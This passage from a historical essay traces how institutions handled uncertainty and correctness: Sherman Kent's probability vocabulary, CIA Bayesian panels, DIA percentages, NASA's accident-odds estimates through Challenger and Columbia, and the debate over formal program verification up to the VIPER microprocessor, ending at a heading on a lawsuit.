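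Vague wording also caused trouble elsewhere in government. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. The report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and he took it as encouragement.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, drew up a table to fix the meanings. They first tried 11 phrases, then decided that such fine distinctions claimed more than the evidence could support. The final version had five grades between certainty and impossibility:

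| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and did not allow writers to attach words such as "serious" to it.

Some officials liked the table enough to pin it to their office walls, and a few wanted to print it in every estimate. Others ignored it or laughed. Kent called its most determined opponents the "poets". According to Ciocca et al., when a colleague complained that quoting odds would make the CIA sound like a betting shop, Kent replied, "I'd rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet." One of the poets accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. Kent considered phrases such as "may well" fudging, but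 the poets defended them because they gave readers a sense of the odds when the evidence could not support "probably".

Kent admitted that the poets had one strong argument, that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in 1964 beside Kent's essay, Wark tested how 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials understood such words. For "probably", 90% of the analysts and 86% of the officials gave a figure within ten points of their group's most common answer. For "serious possibility", only about half of each group did, and the answers ranged from about 25% to 95%.

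*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes a later experiment with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They read sentences that differed only in the phrase expressing probability, and gave a percentage for each. The officers largely agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most other phrases.

These results support the poets' claim that readers would not reliably understand the intended meaning. But they do not justify the poets' own writing, because readers were already turning vague phrases into odds and getting different answers. Kent's scale only partly solved the problem, since a reader who had never seen the table could still misread "probable". Printing the percentage beside the word would have prevented this.

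Kent lacked the authority to impose even the table. Foster left early, and nobody could forbid the director of the CIA to rewrite a sentence in a meeting. Kent gave up on an official vocabulary and tried to win colleagues over individually, which he called a "guerrilla strategy". When the CIA republished his essay decades later, the introduction said that the effort to quantify such judgements "did not prevail". Because the refusal was open, however, Kent had arguments to answer, and the refusal took up much of his essay. The Polaris managers, by contrast, did not need to argue against a method whose requirements they could meet with a diagram.

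### The CIA's Bayesian trials

From 1967, CIA researchers studied another way to get numbers from analysts, using Bayes' theorem, an 18th-century rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The analyst judges how likely each piece of evidence would be if war were coming and if it were not. The formula then gives the new probability of war.

Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, gives an example from 1976. An analyst starts with a 10% probability that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is in a state of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks that the minister would be 99% likely to say this if an attack were planned, and 80% likely if not. The revised probability is:

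(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.12

The remark barely changes the estimate because the minister would probably have made it anyway.

*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a 1972 article by the former CIA analyst Zlotnick, reports objections to using numerical probabilities in intelligence analysis. Critics said that analysts would never agree on the figures, and that most analysts were better with words than with numbers. Zlotnick replied to the first objection that analysts already disagreed, and that numbers only made the disagreement visible. He replied to the second that people had always put numbers on their beliefs when they placed bets.

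But Zlotnick's tests also revealed problems that the formula could not fix. For instance, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba would also tend to disbelieve refugees who reported seeing them there. Zlotnick pointed out that ordinary analysis had the same weakness.

The CIA tried the Bayesian method on a live crisis in September 1969, when some officers feared that the Soviet Union would attack China. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six analysts from different offices gave starting probabilities between 20% and 85%. Each week they made a new intuitive estimate and judged the latest evidence for the Bayesian calculation. No attack came, so lower estimates were closer to the truth. The Bayesian figure was always lower than the intuitive one for five of the analysts and always higher for the sixth, who had started at 85%.

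This was one event, and any method that tended to lower the estimates would have looked good. Fisk recommended the Bayesian method as an accounting system, because it recorded which evidence had influenced each analyst. He was careful not to call it a better way to forecast. One analyst treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another took it as a strong sign of peace. Two participants praised the exercise for making the offices exchange ideas, but neither mentioned accuracy.

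William Colby, who became CIA director in 1973, ordered the agency to experiment with such methods. The agency set up small staffs, and Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, reports on their first three and a half years. The staffs ran regular Bayesian panels on the chances of a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between China and the Soviet Union, and a war between Israel and its neighbours.

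For each report, panel members submitted whatever evidence they thought relevant. A coordinator combined the items into one list without naming the contributors. The analysts then judged the items separately, and the report showed the resulting probabilities on a graph, with the range of opinion. Schweitzer thought readers might like the reports more for their brevity than for the method.

At first the panels' charts showed which line belonged to which analyst, and a few analysts adjusted their figures to get the result they wanted. This manipulation nearly stopped after the coordinators took the names off the Bayesian chart and added a separate chart where analysts could publish their hunches under their own names.

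Schweitzer found that the calculations moved towards a firm answer sooner than the analysts' intuition did. This unsettled the analysts at first, but most later said they agreed with the result. The reports correctly indicated that no war was coming in the periods they covered, but an analyst who wrote "no war" every month would also have been right. The panels therefore never tested whether the method could warn of a war.

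Heuer writes that the analysts' first reaction ranged from scepticism to hostility, but that afterwards they typically called the work interesting and well worth doing. Heuer headed the division that ran the projects, so he had an interest in their success. Being able to say that Colby, the director, liked the work "opened many doors—and minds".

Yet analysts rarely took the methods back to their own work. They saw each coup or election as unique, and they suspected the methods staff of changing the question to suit the technique. Heuer partly agreed, writing that most factors that mattered in foreign policy could not be quantified. He expected the essay to remain the main form of intelligence estimate, and called his division's influence on other analysts modest. The analysts had taken part in a special project and then gone back to writing essays, without refusing the method or pretending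 to use it.

### Percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency

The strongest demand for numbers came from the people who read the reports. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state and national security adviser, wanted "betting odds" on foreign events, and senior Pentagon officials complained about vague language. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, responded. Its director, Daniel Graham, had worked under Kent, and he had Kent's table printed inside the cover of the agency's estimates. In January 1976 the DIA began testing percentages in some of its reports.

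The agency asked 750 readers for their opinion, and 128 replied. Most of the 128 liked the percentages, but readers with no interest in them may not have replied. From July the agency put a percentage on every major judgement in one series of short reports. But none of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 CIA study mentioned such scales as an example to follow.

The practice continued until at least August 1977 and probably died out within about two years. In the 2026 book *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, Marchio attributes much of its decline to the departure of its supporters. Robert Ellsworth, its main advocate at the Pentagon, left in January 1977, and DIA director Samuel Wilson left seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had doubted that quantifying uncertainty "could be done or would be useful".

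Some DIA analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. The agency could have checked whether events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But Don Mathis, one of the analysts who wrote the reports, told Marchio that nobody had consistently tracked the accuracy of the judgements. The agency therefore had no record to show whether the critics were right.

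## NASA's accident odds from Apollo to the Shuttle, 1961 to 2011

NASA's successes and failures were public, so anybody could compare its accident odds with the results. After some early attempts during the Apollo programme, the agency largely avoided calculating the risk of a whole mission until 1986. Its managers nonetheless quoted odds of a Space Shuttle accident that were too low by a factor of about 1,000.

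### The Apollo estimate

From 1961, Apollo's aim was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home. Fault trees were new at the time, and NASA experimented with them on Apollo, according to Boyer (2018) of the Johnson Space Center. NASA also set numerical goals, which its *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives as a 90% chance of completing the landing mission and a 99.9% chance of returning the crew safely.

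The same report shows how hard the goals were to reach. A mission needs every stage of the rocket and both spacecraft to work, so their reliabilities multiply. With the values in the contracts, the calculation for the three rocket stages, the guidance unit, the command and service module and the lunar module was:

0.907 × 0.916 × 0.941 × 0.992 × 0.964 × 0.987 ≈ 0.74

NASA reported that Apollo had a 73% chance of mission success and a 96% chance of keeping the crew safe. The crew safety figure meant losing one crew in 25 missions, while the goal allowed one in 1,000. Both figures came from reliability targets that NASA and its contractors had assigned to each part. Predictions based on equipment data were not yet available.

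Harry Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) put Apollo's chance of success below 5%, a much gloomier figure that became famous. NASA's administrator stopped the work, fearing that such figures would do "irreparable harm". Jones took both the figure and the administrator's words from Bell and Esch (1989), *The Space Shuttle*, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. That article, published 20 years after the first Moon landing, is the earliest known source for them.

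NASA's own account is more cautious. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) introduces the story with "Legend has it" and gives no figure. The 2011 second edition drops the word "legend" and calls the early estimates "disappointingly low (and suspect)".

The outline of the story is probably true, since several NASA specialists repeat it, although they may all have heard it from the same source. The 5% and the administrator's words are much less certain. Some of the work also continued. *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program*, a paper written while the programme was running, describes engineers modelling a typical crewed mission and concludes that their predictions had helped designers.

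Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain how a calculation could come out so low. The analysts used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for each subsystem, as careful engineers do when they design a part. If a mission has 60 steps and each works 99% of the time, the chance that all 60 work is 55%. If the analyst enters 95% for each step to be cautious, the result falls below 5%.

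Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and all seven crews came home. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, the odds against six or more landings would have been about 10 million to one. Jones thinks that fear of the risk, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, drove people to make Apollo safer than anyone had predicted. If so, the alarming estimates were useful. But many at NASA drew the opposite lesson from the landings. Apollo's head of reliability and safety concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything", and that careful design was what reduced risk.

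### Failure modes and effects analysis

NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers take one component at a time, list the ways it could fail, and work out what each failure would do to the rest of the vehicle. They try to change the design to remove any single failure that could destroy the vehicle, and put those they cannot remove on a critical items list. On the Shuttle, "Criticality 1" meant that the failure alone would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and "1R" meant that one backup would have to fail too.

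This method works well for finding single weak points, and Apollo engineers used it to remove many of them. But it ignores how likely each failure is and examines failures one at a time. A valve that would destroy the vehicle if it failed is ranked Criticality 1, even if it fails only once in a million flights. Two pumps that back each other up rank lower, as 1R, even if each fails once in 100 flights and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause. Both pumps would then fail together about once in 1,000 flights, making them about 1,000 times more dangerous than the valve.

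NASA's managers had a reason to distrust probabilities, because the agency was always flying new machines and had few failure records. Paté-Cornell and Dillon reply that probabilistic risk assessment is most useful when such records are scarce, because it builds on data about the parts.

### The odds before Challenger

The Shuttle first flew in 1981. NASA soon had to estimate the probability of an accident because it planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe that carried plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about one launch in 40. NASA then "decided to assume" one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000. An Air Force review found "no quantitative justification at all" for these numbers and suggested about one in 100. The Johnson Space Center's analysis used one in 100,000.

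Jones blames the accidents that followed on the decision to stop analysing risk during Apollo, which Jones argues led NASA to put the Shuttle's crew beside the fuel tank without an escape system. The booster figures suggest that a risk study might not have been enough, because NASA already had a failure rate from experience and replaced it with a lower one.

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA estimates of the odds of losing a Shuttle. Working engineers put the odds at roughly one in 100, while managers put them at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle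 every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

A range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100, but not to one in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the rockets Ullian counted had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

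For the main engines, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman also made a rough estimate of the risk from the main engines. They had run for 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this rate meant one surprise per engine in 500 missions. The Shuttle had three engines but could abort on two, so he put the engine risk for the whole mission at one in 500 or worse, before counting the faults that engineers already knew about.

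Rocketdyne's engineers were also optimistic about their company's product, so the table does not divide simply into honest engineers and deluded managers. Some people also gave their estimates after the accident, when it was easier to state a high risk openly. Ullian's count is the strongest evidence because it did not depend on anyone's opinion of the Shuttle.

Managers had also treated warnings as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

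The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident didn't prove much either, because with so few flights the 95% upper limit on the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight was still about 12%.

### Checking the odds against the flights

In February 2003 NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, on the 113th flight. If every flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, the chance of two or more losses in 113 flights is:

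1 − (1 − p)¹¹³ − 113p(1 − p)¹¹²

The two terms after the 1 are the chances of no loss and of exactly one.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 113 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 6 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | about 31% |

Two accidents are too few to show whether the true risk per flight was one in 50 or one in 200, but they effectively rule out the managers' figure of one in 100,000. At that risk, the chance of a loss in the first 25 flights was about one in 4,000, so Challenger alone was strong evidence against it. Yet Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, reports that NASA's chief engineer still gave the risk as "10 to the minus 5" after the accident, based on engineering judgement.

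### Risk studies after Challenger

NASA first responded to the Challenger accident by reviewing its failure modes and effects analysis, and the critical items list grew from 2,369 entries to 4,686. The longer list made it harder to decide what to fix first, and in October 1986 a House committee wrote that without failure probabilities it was unclear how NASA could concentrate on the most critical systems. In January 1988 the Slay Committee, which reviewed how NASA managed Shuttle risk, recommended applying probabilistic risk assessment as early as possible.

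Many people at NASA still resisted. Some said that a full PRA cost too much and that the agency should spend the money on strengthening the Shuttle instead. Paté-Cornell and Dillon answer that somebody first has to decide which part to strengthen. Others thought that probabilities based partly on judgement were too subjective to trust. That was a fair worry, but the figure of one in 100,000 was also a judgement, and the people who gave it had not shown their reasoning.

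NASA agreed to some trials of PRA by outside contractors. One examined the auxiliary power units that drove the orbiter's hydraulic systems. An FMEA had identified 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on the critical items list. Apostolakis reports that the PRA traced 99% of the risk of losing the vehicle or crew to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the list. The analysts also found that adding units did not always make the orbiter safer, because each one was a backup but also another possible source of fire. The units burned hydrazine, a fuel that can leak and explode.

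The trials showed what PRA could add, and NASA commissioned more studies. But NASA did not replace FMEA, which it still required on all safety-related projects in 2002.

The Galileo launch required another study, this time an independent one, and its median estimate was one Shuttle failure in 78 ascents. NASA concluded that the risk to the public from the probe's plutonium was still low, and launched Galileo in 1989. Within a few years of Challenger, NASA had accepted a failure estimate more than 1,000 times higher than its managers' old figure, but used it to approve a launch.

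In 1995 NASA paid for the first study meant to cover every phase of a flight. It estimated, with 90% confidence, one loss in 76 to 230 flights. The analysts left out some components and outside causes to save money. The record of two losses in 113 flights was slightly worse than the estimated range but compatible with it. If the true risk had been one in 131, near the middle of the range, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 21%. Only the Columbia loss tests the estimate, because the analysts already knew about Challenger.

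This study had more influence. Managers decided to use PRA when choosing safety upgrades, and in July 1996 the NASA administrator ordered a software tool for this. The administrator complained that the agency had spent billions of dollars on upgrades since 1992 without knowing how much safer they made the Shuttle. The tool's early version could not build fault trees or properly handle common-cause failures, which were among the main reasons for moving beyond FMEA.

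### The heat-shield tiles and Columbia

In the early 1990s, after several flights had come back with damaged tiles, NASA commissioned Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck to study the heat shield. They attributed about 10% of the total risk of losing a Shuttle to the black tiles on the orbiter's underside, which protected it from the heat of re-entry. They also found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk, so inspectors could check the most dangerous ones first.

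By then the Shuttle had lost only two tiles in flight. One had a weak bond, and debris had hit the other, probably insulating foam from the external fuel tank. NASA's Marshall centre was responsible for the tank and its Kennedy centre for the tiles, so a decision about foam at Marshall could change the risk to the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon used this in 2001 as an example of why analysts should look at the whole vehicle.

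The study gave NASA a better order for its inspections, but foam kept falling. In the late 1990s the agency stopped using Freon to apply the foam to comply with a federal directive, and debris strikes increased. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that the change raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80%.

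Columbia's crew of seven died in 2003 because foam had punctured the front edge of a wing during launch, and hot gas entered the hole on re-entry. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had warned about foam debris, but their study did not predict this accident because it ranked the tiles, and the foam had broken a carbon panel.

### Crew-safety requirements since Columbia

Five months after the accident, Apostolakis placed NASA in the first of three phases of accepting PRA, in which safety specialists are still sceptical of it. Traditional safety rules remained in force, and NASA had no guidelines on which probabilities were acceptable.

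This changed over the following years. Risk estimates influenced the choice of mission plan in NASA's study of how to return astronauts to the Moon. For its newer rockets, the agency returned to the Apollo layout, with a capsule on top and a launch escape system. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had set probabilistic safety thresholds and goals for vehicles carrying crews to the International Space Station, and it intended to set probabilistic requirements for any new vehicle it acquired to carry people. NASA still teaches PRA, and the reading list in its *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a set of slides filed in 2025, includes the 1989 *IEEE Spectrum* article.

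A crewed spacecraft may never fly often enough to show that it meets such a requirement. Showing that the risk is no higher than one in 100 would take about 300 flights without a loss, and the Shuttle flew only 135 times in 30 years. NASA therefore depends on calculation, but even a good calculation can miss much of the risk. In 2011 analysts used what they had learned from both Shuttle accidents to estimate the risk of each past flight, and put the risk of the first at one in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then removed the knowledge gained from the accidents and concluded that, just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown.

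An error that large supports the critics who say that analysts overlook important scenarios. But a risk of one in 12 was also more than 8,000 times the managers' figure. Benjamin and colleagues propose keeping PRA and adding a margin for unknown and underestimated dangers, so that a new vehicle's calculated risk has to be well below the permitted level. The margin could shrink with experience. For the Shuttle and three other launch systems they examined, the total risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed the problems that flights revealed.

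## The dispute over proving programs correct, 1967 to 1996

NASA could check its accident odds against its flight record. Some computer scientists hoped to avoid estimating odds by proving programs correct, and they expected proof to replace much of the testing. Most programmers kept testing, and in the late 1970s three academics tried to show that proof could never do what its supporters expected.

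### What the champions promised

In 1967 the American computer scientist Robert Floyd proposed attaching statements to points in a program. Each statement says what must be true whenever the computer reaches that point, and the programmer proves that it follows from the earlier statements and the code in between. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare turned the idea into a set of logical rules based on preconditions and postconditions.

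Floyd's method can also show that a program will eventually stop. *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters to the journal *Communications of the ACM*, includes an example from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University. The program sorts 100 numbers by comparing neighbours, starting at the left:

- If two neighbours are in the right order, it moves one place to the right.
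- If they are in the wrong order, it swaps them and moves one place to the left. At the left end it moves right instead.
- It stops when it reaches the 100th place.

The program moves back and forth, so it is not obvious that it ever stops. Maurer used I for its position and U for the number of pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that are not neighbours. The quantity 2U − I + 99 falls at every step:

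| Step | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, move right | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap, move left | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap at the left end, move right | −1 | +1 | −3 |

While the program runs, I is at most 99, so the quantity cannot fall below zero. It starts at 9,998 or less, so the program must stop in fewer than 10,000 steps. Testing every case would be impossible, because 100 different numbers can start in more than 10^157 orders.

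Hoare expected proofs to make programs more reliable, better documented and easier to move between computers. He wrote in 1969 that if the program, the hardware and the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) were all proved correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results. He admitted that proving programs was still hard even for very good programmers, and might work only for simple designs.

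The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing could show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He advised programmers to develop the program and its proof together, because proving a finished program only gave them more work.

### The argument of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the best-known attack on this programme in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They predicted that program verification was "bound to fail", basing this on how mathematicians come to trust a theorem.

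A written proof is not enough for that, they argued. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. In a more recent case, American and Japanese groups announced contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group supported the American result.

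Mathematicians catch mistakes because they are interested in each other's work. They explain a new proof to colleagues, referee it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it to prove other results. If the theorem holds up through years of this, they come to trust it.

De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs could never go through this process. The proof of even a small program could fill dozens of pages without containing one interesting idea. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote. That meant nobody would correct it or borrow from it, and programmers could only accept it on faith.

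De Millo and colleagues did not expect computers to solve the problem. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of output and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer might then remove safeguards that seemed unnecessary. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had already left out provisions for handling errors, reasoning that verified programs should have no errors. De Millo and colleagues added that in practice the answer would always be "NOT VERIFIED", because every large program has faults.

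De Millo and colleagues also doubted that anyone could write the specifications. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications for real systems were often as long as the programs, and they changed daily or even hourly. Changing one line could break a program unpredictably, so a proof of the old version might not apply to the new one. De Millo and colleagues also saw no reason to think that large proofs could be built from small ones, as verifiers hoped.

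Two of their objections would apply even if proofs took no effort. Customers' requirements are informal, so somebody has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof can show that the translation is correct. A proof is also worth less if programmers have adjusted the specification to fit the program, which they often do during development.

The objections about length, boredom and constant change were about the effort verification required, although De Millo and colleagues presented them as proof that it was impossible. Effort was a strong argument in 1979, when they could say that nobody had yet verified a working system. They urged programmers to aim for reliability instead of perfection and to build on general components that many people had examined and used.

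### Replies to the 1979 paper

Most of the programmers and managers who wrote to the journal were delighted. Richard Hill, who worked for a market research company in Switzerland, preferred a program with two bugs now to a perfect one next year. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 48% of their staff time maintaining and improving programs. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of that time, or about 8% of all staff time. Enhancements for users took another 40% of it, which a proof would not have saved. But the figures left out the damage that errors did to users, which matters much more in aircraft software than in payroll software.

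Dijkstra called the paper a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered more calmly in a letter to the journal, comparing programmers who relied on testing to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by trying it on diagrams. He did not insist on formal proofs, but suggested that programmers should convince readers their programs were correct, as mathematicians do with theorems. The journal's policy on publishing programs had rules for indentation and comments but none about evidence of correctness.

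In a later note on this *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport criticised the paper for framing the debate as a choice between a reasonable engineering approach that ignored verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters defended. He conceded that there had been "quite a few" such supporters.

Maurer replied to the paper point by point. He agreed that no proof could show that a specification matched what users wanted, and said that verifiers now treated this as a separate, informal task. But he rejected the claim that large proofs could not be built from small ones. A program with ten subroutines needs eleven proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program, and a change to one subroutine leaves most of the other proofs untouched. He also argued that it did not matter that nobody would read the proofs, because nobody read the machine code that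 compilers produced.

Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-printing program correct for about $10,000, and admitted that this was not worth the money.

De Millo and colleagues answered that Maurer had thought about his sorting program on the drive home because it was short and interesting. They doubted he would do the same for a report-writing routine buried in an accounting package. They also pointed out that nobody had objective evidence that proofs found errors as effectively as ordinary testing. This was their best reply, since verifiers were asking programmers to spend far more on a method without having measured its benefit.

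Later work challenged their claim that somebody has to read a proof. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, argued that computers are good at checking long chains of formal steps. By then mathematicians had used proof assistants to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had failed to prove. Reviewers at a leading journal spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres, which relied heavily on computer calculations, but could not check it thoroughly. In response, Hales started a project to check it by computer.

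Asperti and colleagues agreed that mathematics and programming are social activities, but saw formal proof as a way for people to work together on problems too complex for any of them to check alone. They listed verified compilers and verified parts of operating systems among the successes, but conceded that the largest proofs were still tiny compared with a whole modern operating system. Machine checking has since made it practical to rely on very long proofs, including ones that AI systems write, though people still have to read the specification and trust the checker.

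The paper remains divisive. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach* that when an editor was compiling a collection of classic computer science papers, a colleague wanted to leave this one out because it was divisive. In March 2025 Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, published the post *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification*.

### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in an article called *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. Fetzer accepted that people can prove things about a program as a mathematical object. But he argued that a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show whether the machine behaves like the mathematical model. He concluded that no proof could guarantee how a real system would perform, even in theory.

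In ordinary arithmetic, the program that sets a drug dose to five times the patient's weight gives 300 milligrams for 60 kilograms. But if the computer stores the dose as an eight-bit number, the largest value it can hold is 255, and it will typically record 300 as 44. A proof based on a model with eight-bit numbers would reveal the problem. Maurer had written in 1979 that a proof was incomplete until it covered such limits. But no model includes every way a chip can overheat or wear out.

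Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers (1989) protested in a letter to the journal. Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and accused them of killing the messenger.

Fetzer was right that a proof describes a model and can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but the same limit applies to all engineering. The equations for a bridge also describe a model, and a test shows only how one machine behaved on one occasion. Hoare had already allowed in 1969 that the electronics could fail. Fetzer's objection was therefore a good answer to anyone who promised certainty about a physical device, but a poor reason to prefer testing alone.

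The ten researchers referred readers to a report by Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge on a microprocessor called VIPER. But Cohn warned in the report against the way people were advertising the chip.

### What the VIPER team proved

Scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, designed the VIPER chip in the mid-1980s for systems in which a failure could kill people. They kept it simple, made it stop whenever it detected an error, and planned from the start to prove its design correct.

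The team described VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level said what each instruction did, and the next one divided each instruction into stages, called major states. The third showed the main blocks of the chip, such as the arithmetic unit, and the lowest showed the individual logic gates. The team intended to link all four by proof. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, reviewed how far it got:

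| Levels compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and major states | RSRE's proof by hand | Invalid, because Cohn found errors in the major-state description |
| Instructions and major states | Cohn's computer-checked proof | Complete, after corrections |
| Instructions and blocks | Cohn's computer-checked proof | Unfinished |
| Blocks and gates | RSRE's simulation | Many cases checked, but no proof |

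Cohn's completed proof took six months and more than a million steps, but it showed little about the chip. The two descriptions it compared used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not check the arithmetic.

The arithmetic became important at the block level. Cohn worked out what the block design would do for every type of instruction, but did not prove that the results matched the top level, because resources were limited and nobody had developed the theory of binary numbers that the proof needed.

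RSRE checked the gates with a method it called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate gives a low output whenever one input is low, so one simulated case covers both values of the other input. The team ran more than 6,000 such patterns and found design errors that it thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But the team never proved that the patterns covered every case.

The arithmetic unit was too large even for this method. Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 possible combinations, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion a second. The team checked the unit in eight four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for how the slices fitted together.

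### What the advertisements claimed

RSRE's director called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to a newspaper article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). Promotional material said the team had proved the gate-level design. Kershaw, the project's leader, wrote in the abstract of *Dependable systems using 'VIPER'* (1989) that a "complete chain of proof" connected the gates to the specification.

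Cohn (1989), in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, argued that nobody can prove anything about a designer's intentions or a physical chip, only about written descriptions of them. Anyone who calls a chip "verified" should therefore, in Cohn's view, say which descriptions the proof compared, what they left out and what the proof assumed. The top-level description of the VIPER chip, for example, left out what happened when an operator reset the chip or when the memory failed to respond.

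The descriptions could also be wrong. Cohn swapped the names of two connections when first translating the block diagram into logic, yet the results looked plausible. Cohn found the mistake much later, by chance.

The manufacturers were already making chips when Cohn's work began, and they seem to have worked from different documents. The errors Cohn found in the descriptions did not appear in the chips. This spared users the errors, but it also meant that they could learn little about the chips from the proofs. Cohn warned that treating the advertisements as a guarantee against design failure "could have catastrophic results".

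NASA commissioned Brock and Hunt's review from Computational Logic, a firm in Texas. Brock and Hunt called the claims of formal verification "unfounded". They also found that the specification did not define correct addition for signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program added two integers correctly.

Hunt was not a neutral judge, because he had designed and verified a chip of his own, and the review repeatedly compares VIPER with that chip's successor. But Cohn had reached the same conclusion while working on VIPER, and Kershaw largely accepted it in a foreword to the review. Kershaw conceded that the proof was incomplete and that, as Fetzer had pointed out, nobody could strictly claim to have proved a physical device correct. Brock and Hunt still praised the team for specifying VIPER more thoroughly than traditional engineering would have allowed.

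### The Charter Technologies lawsuit

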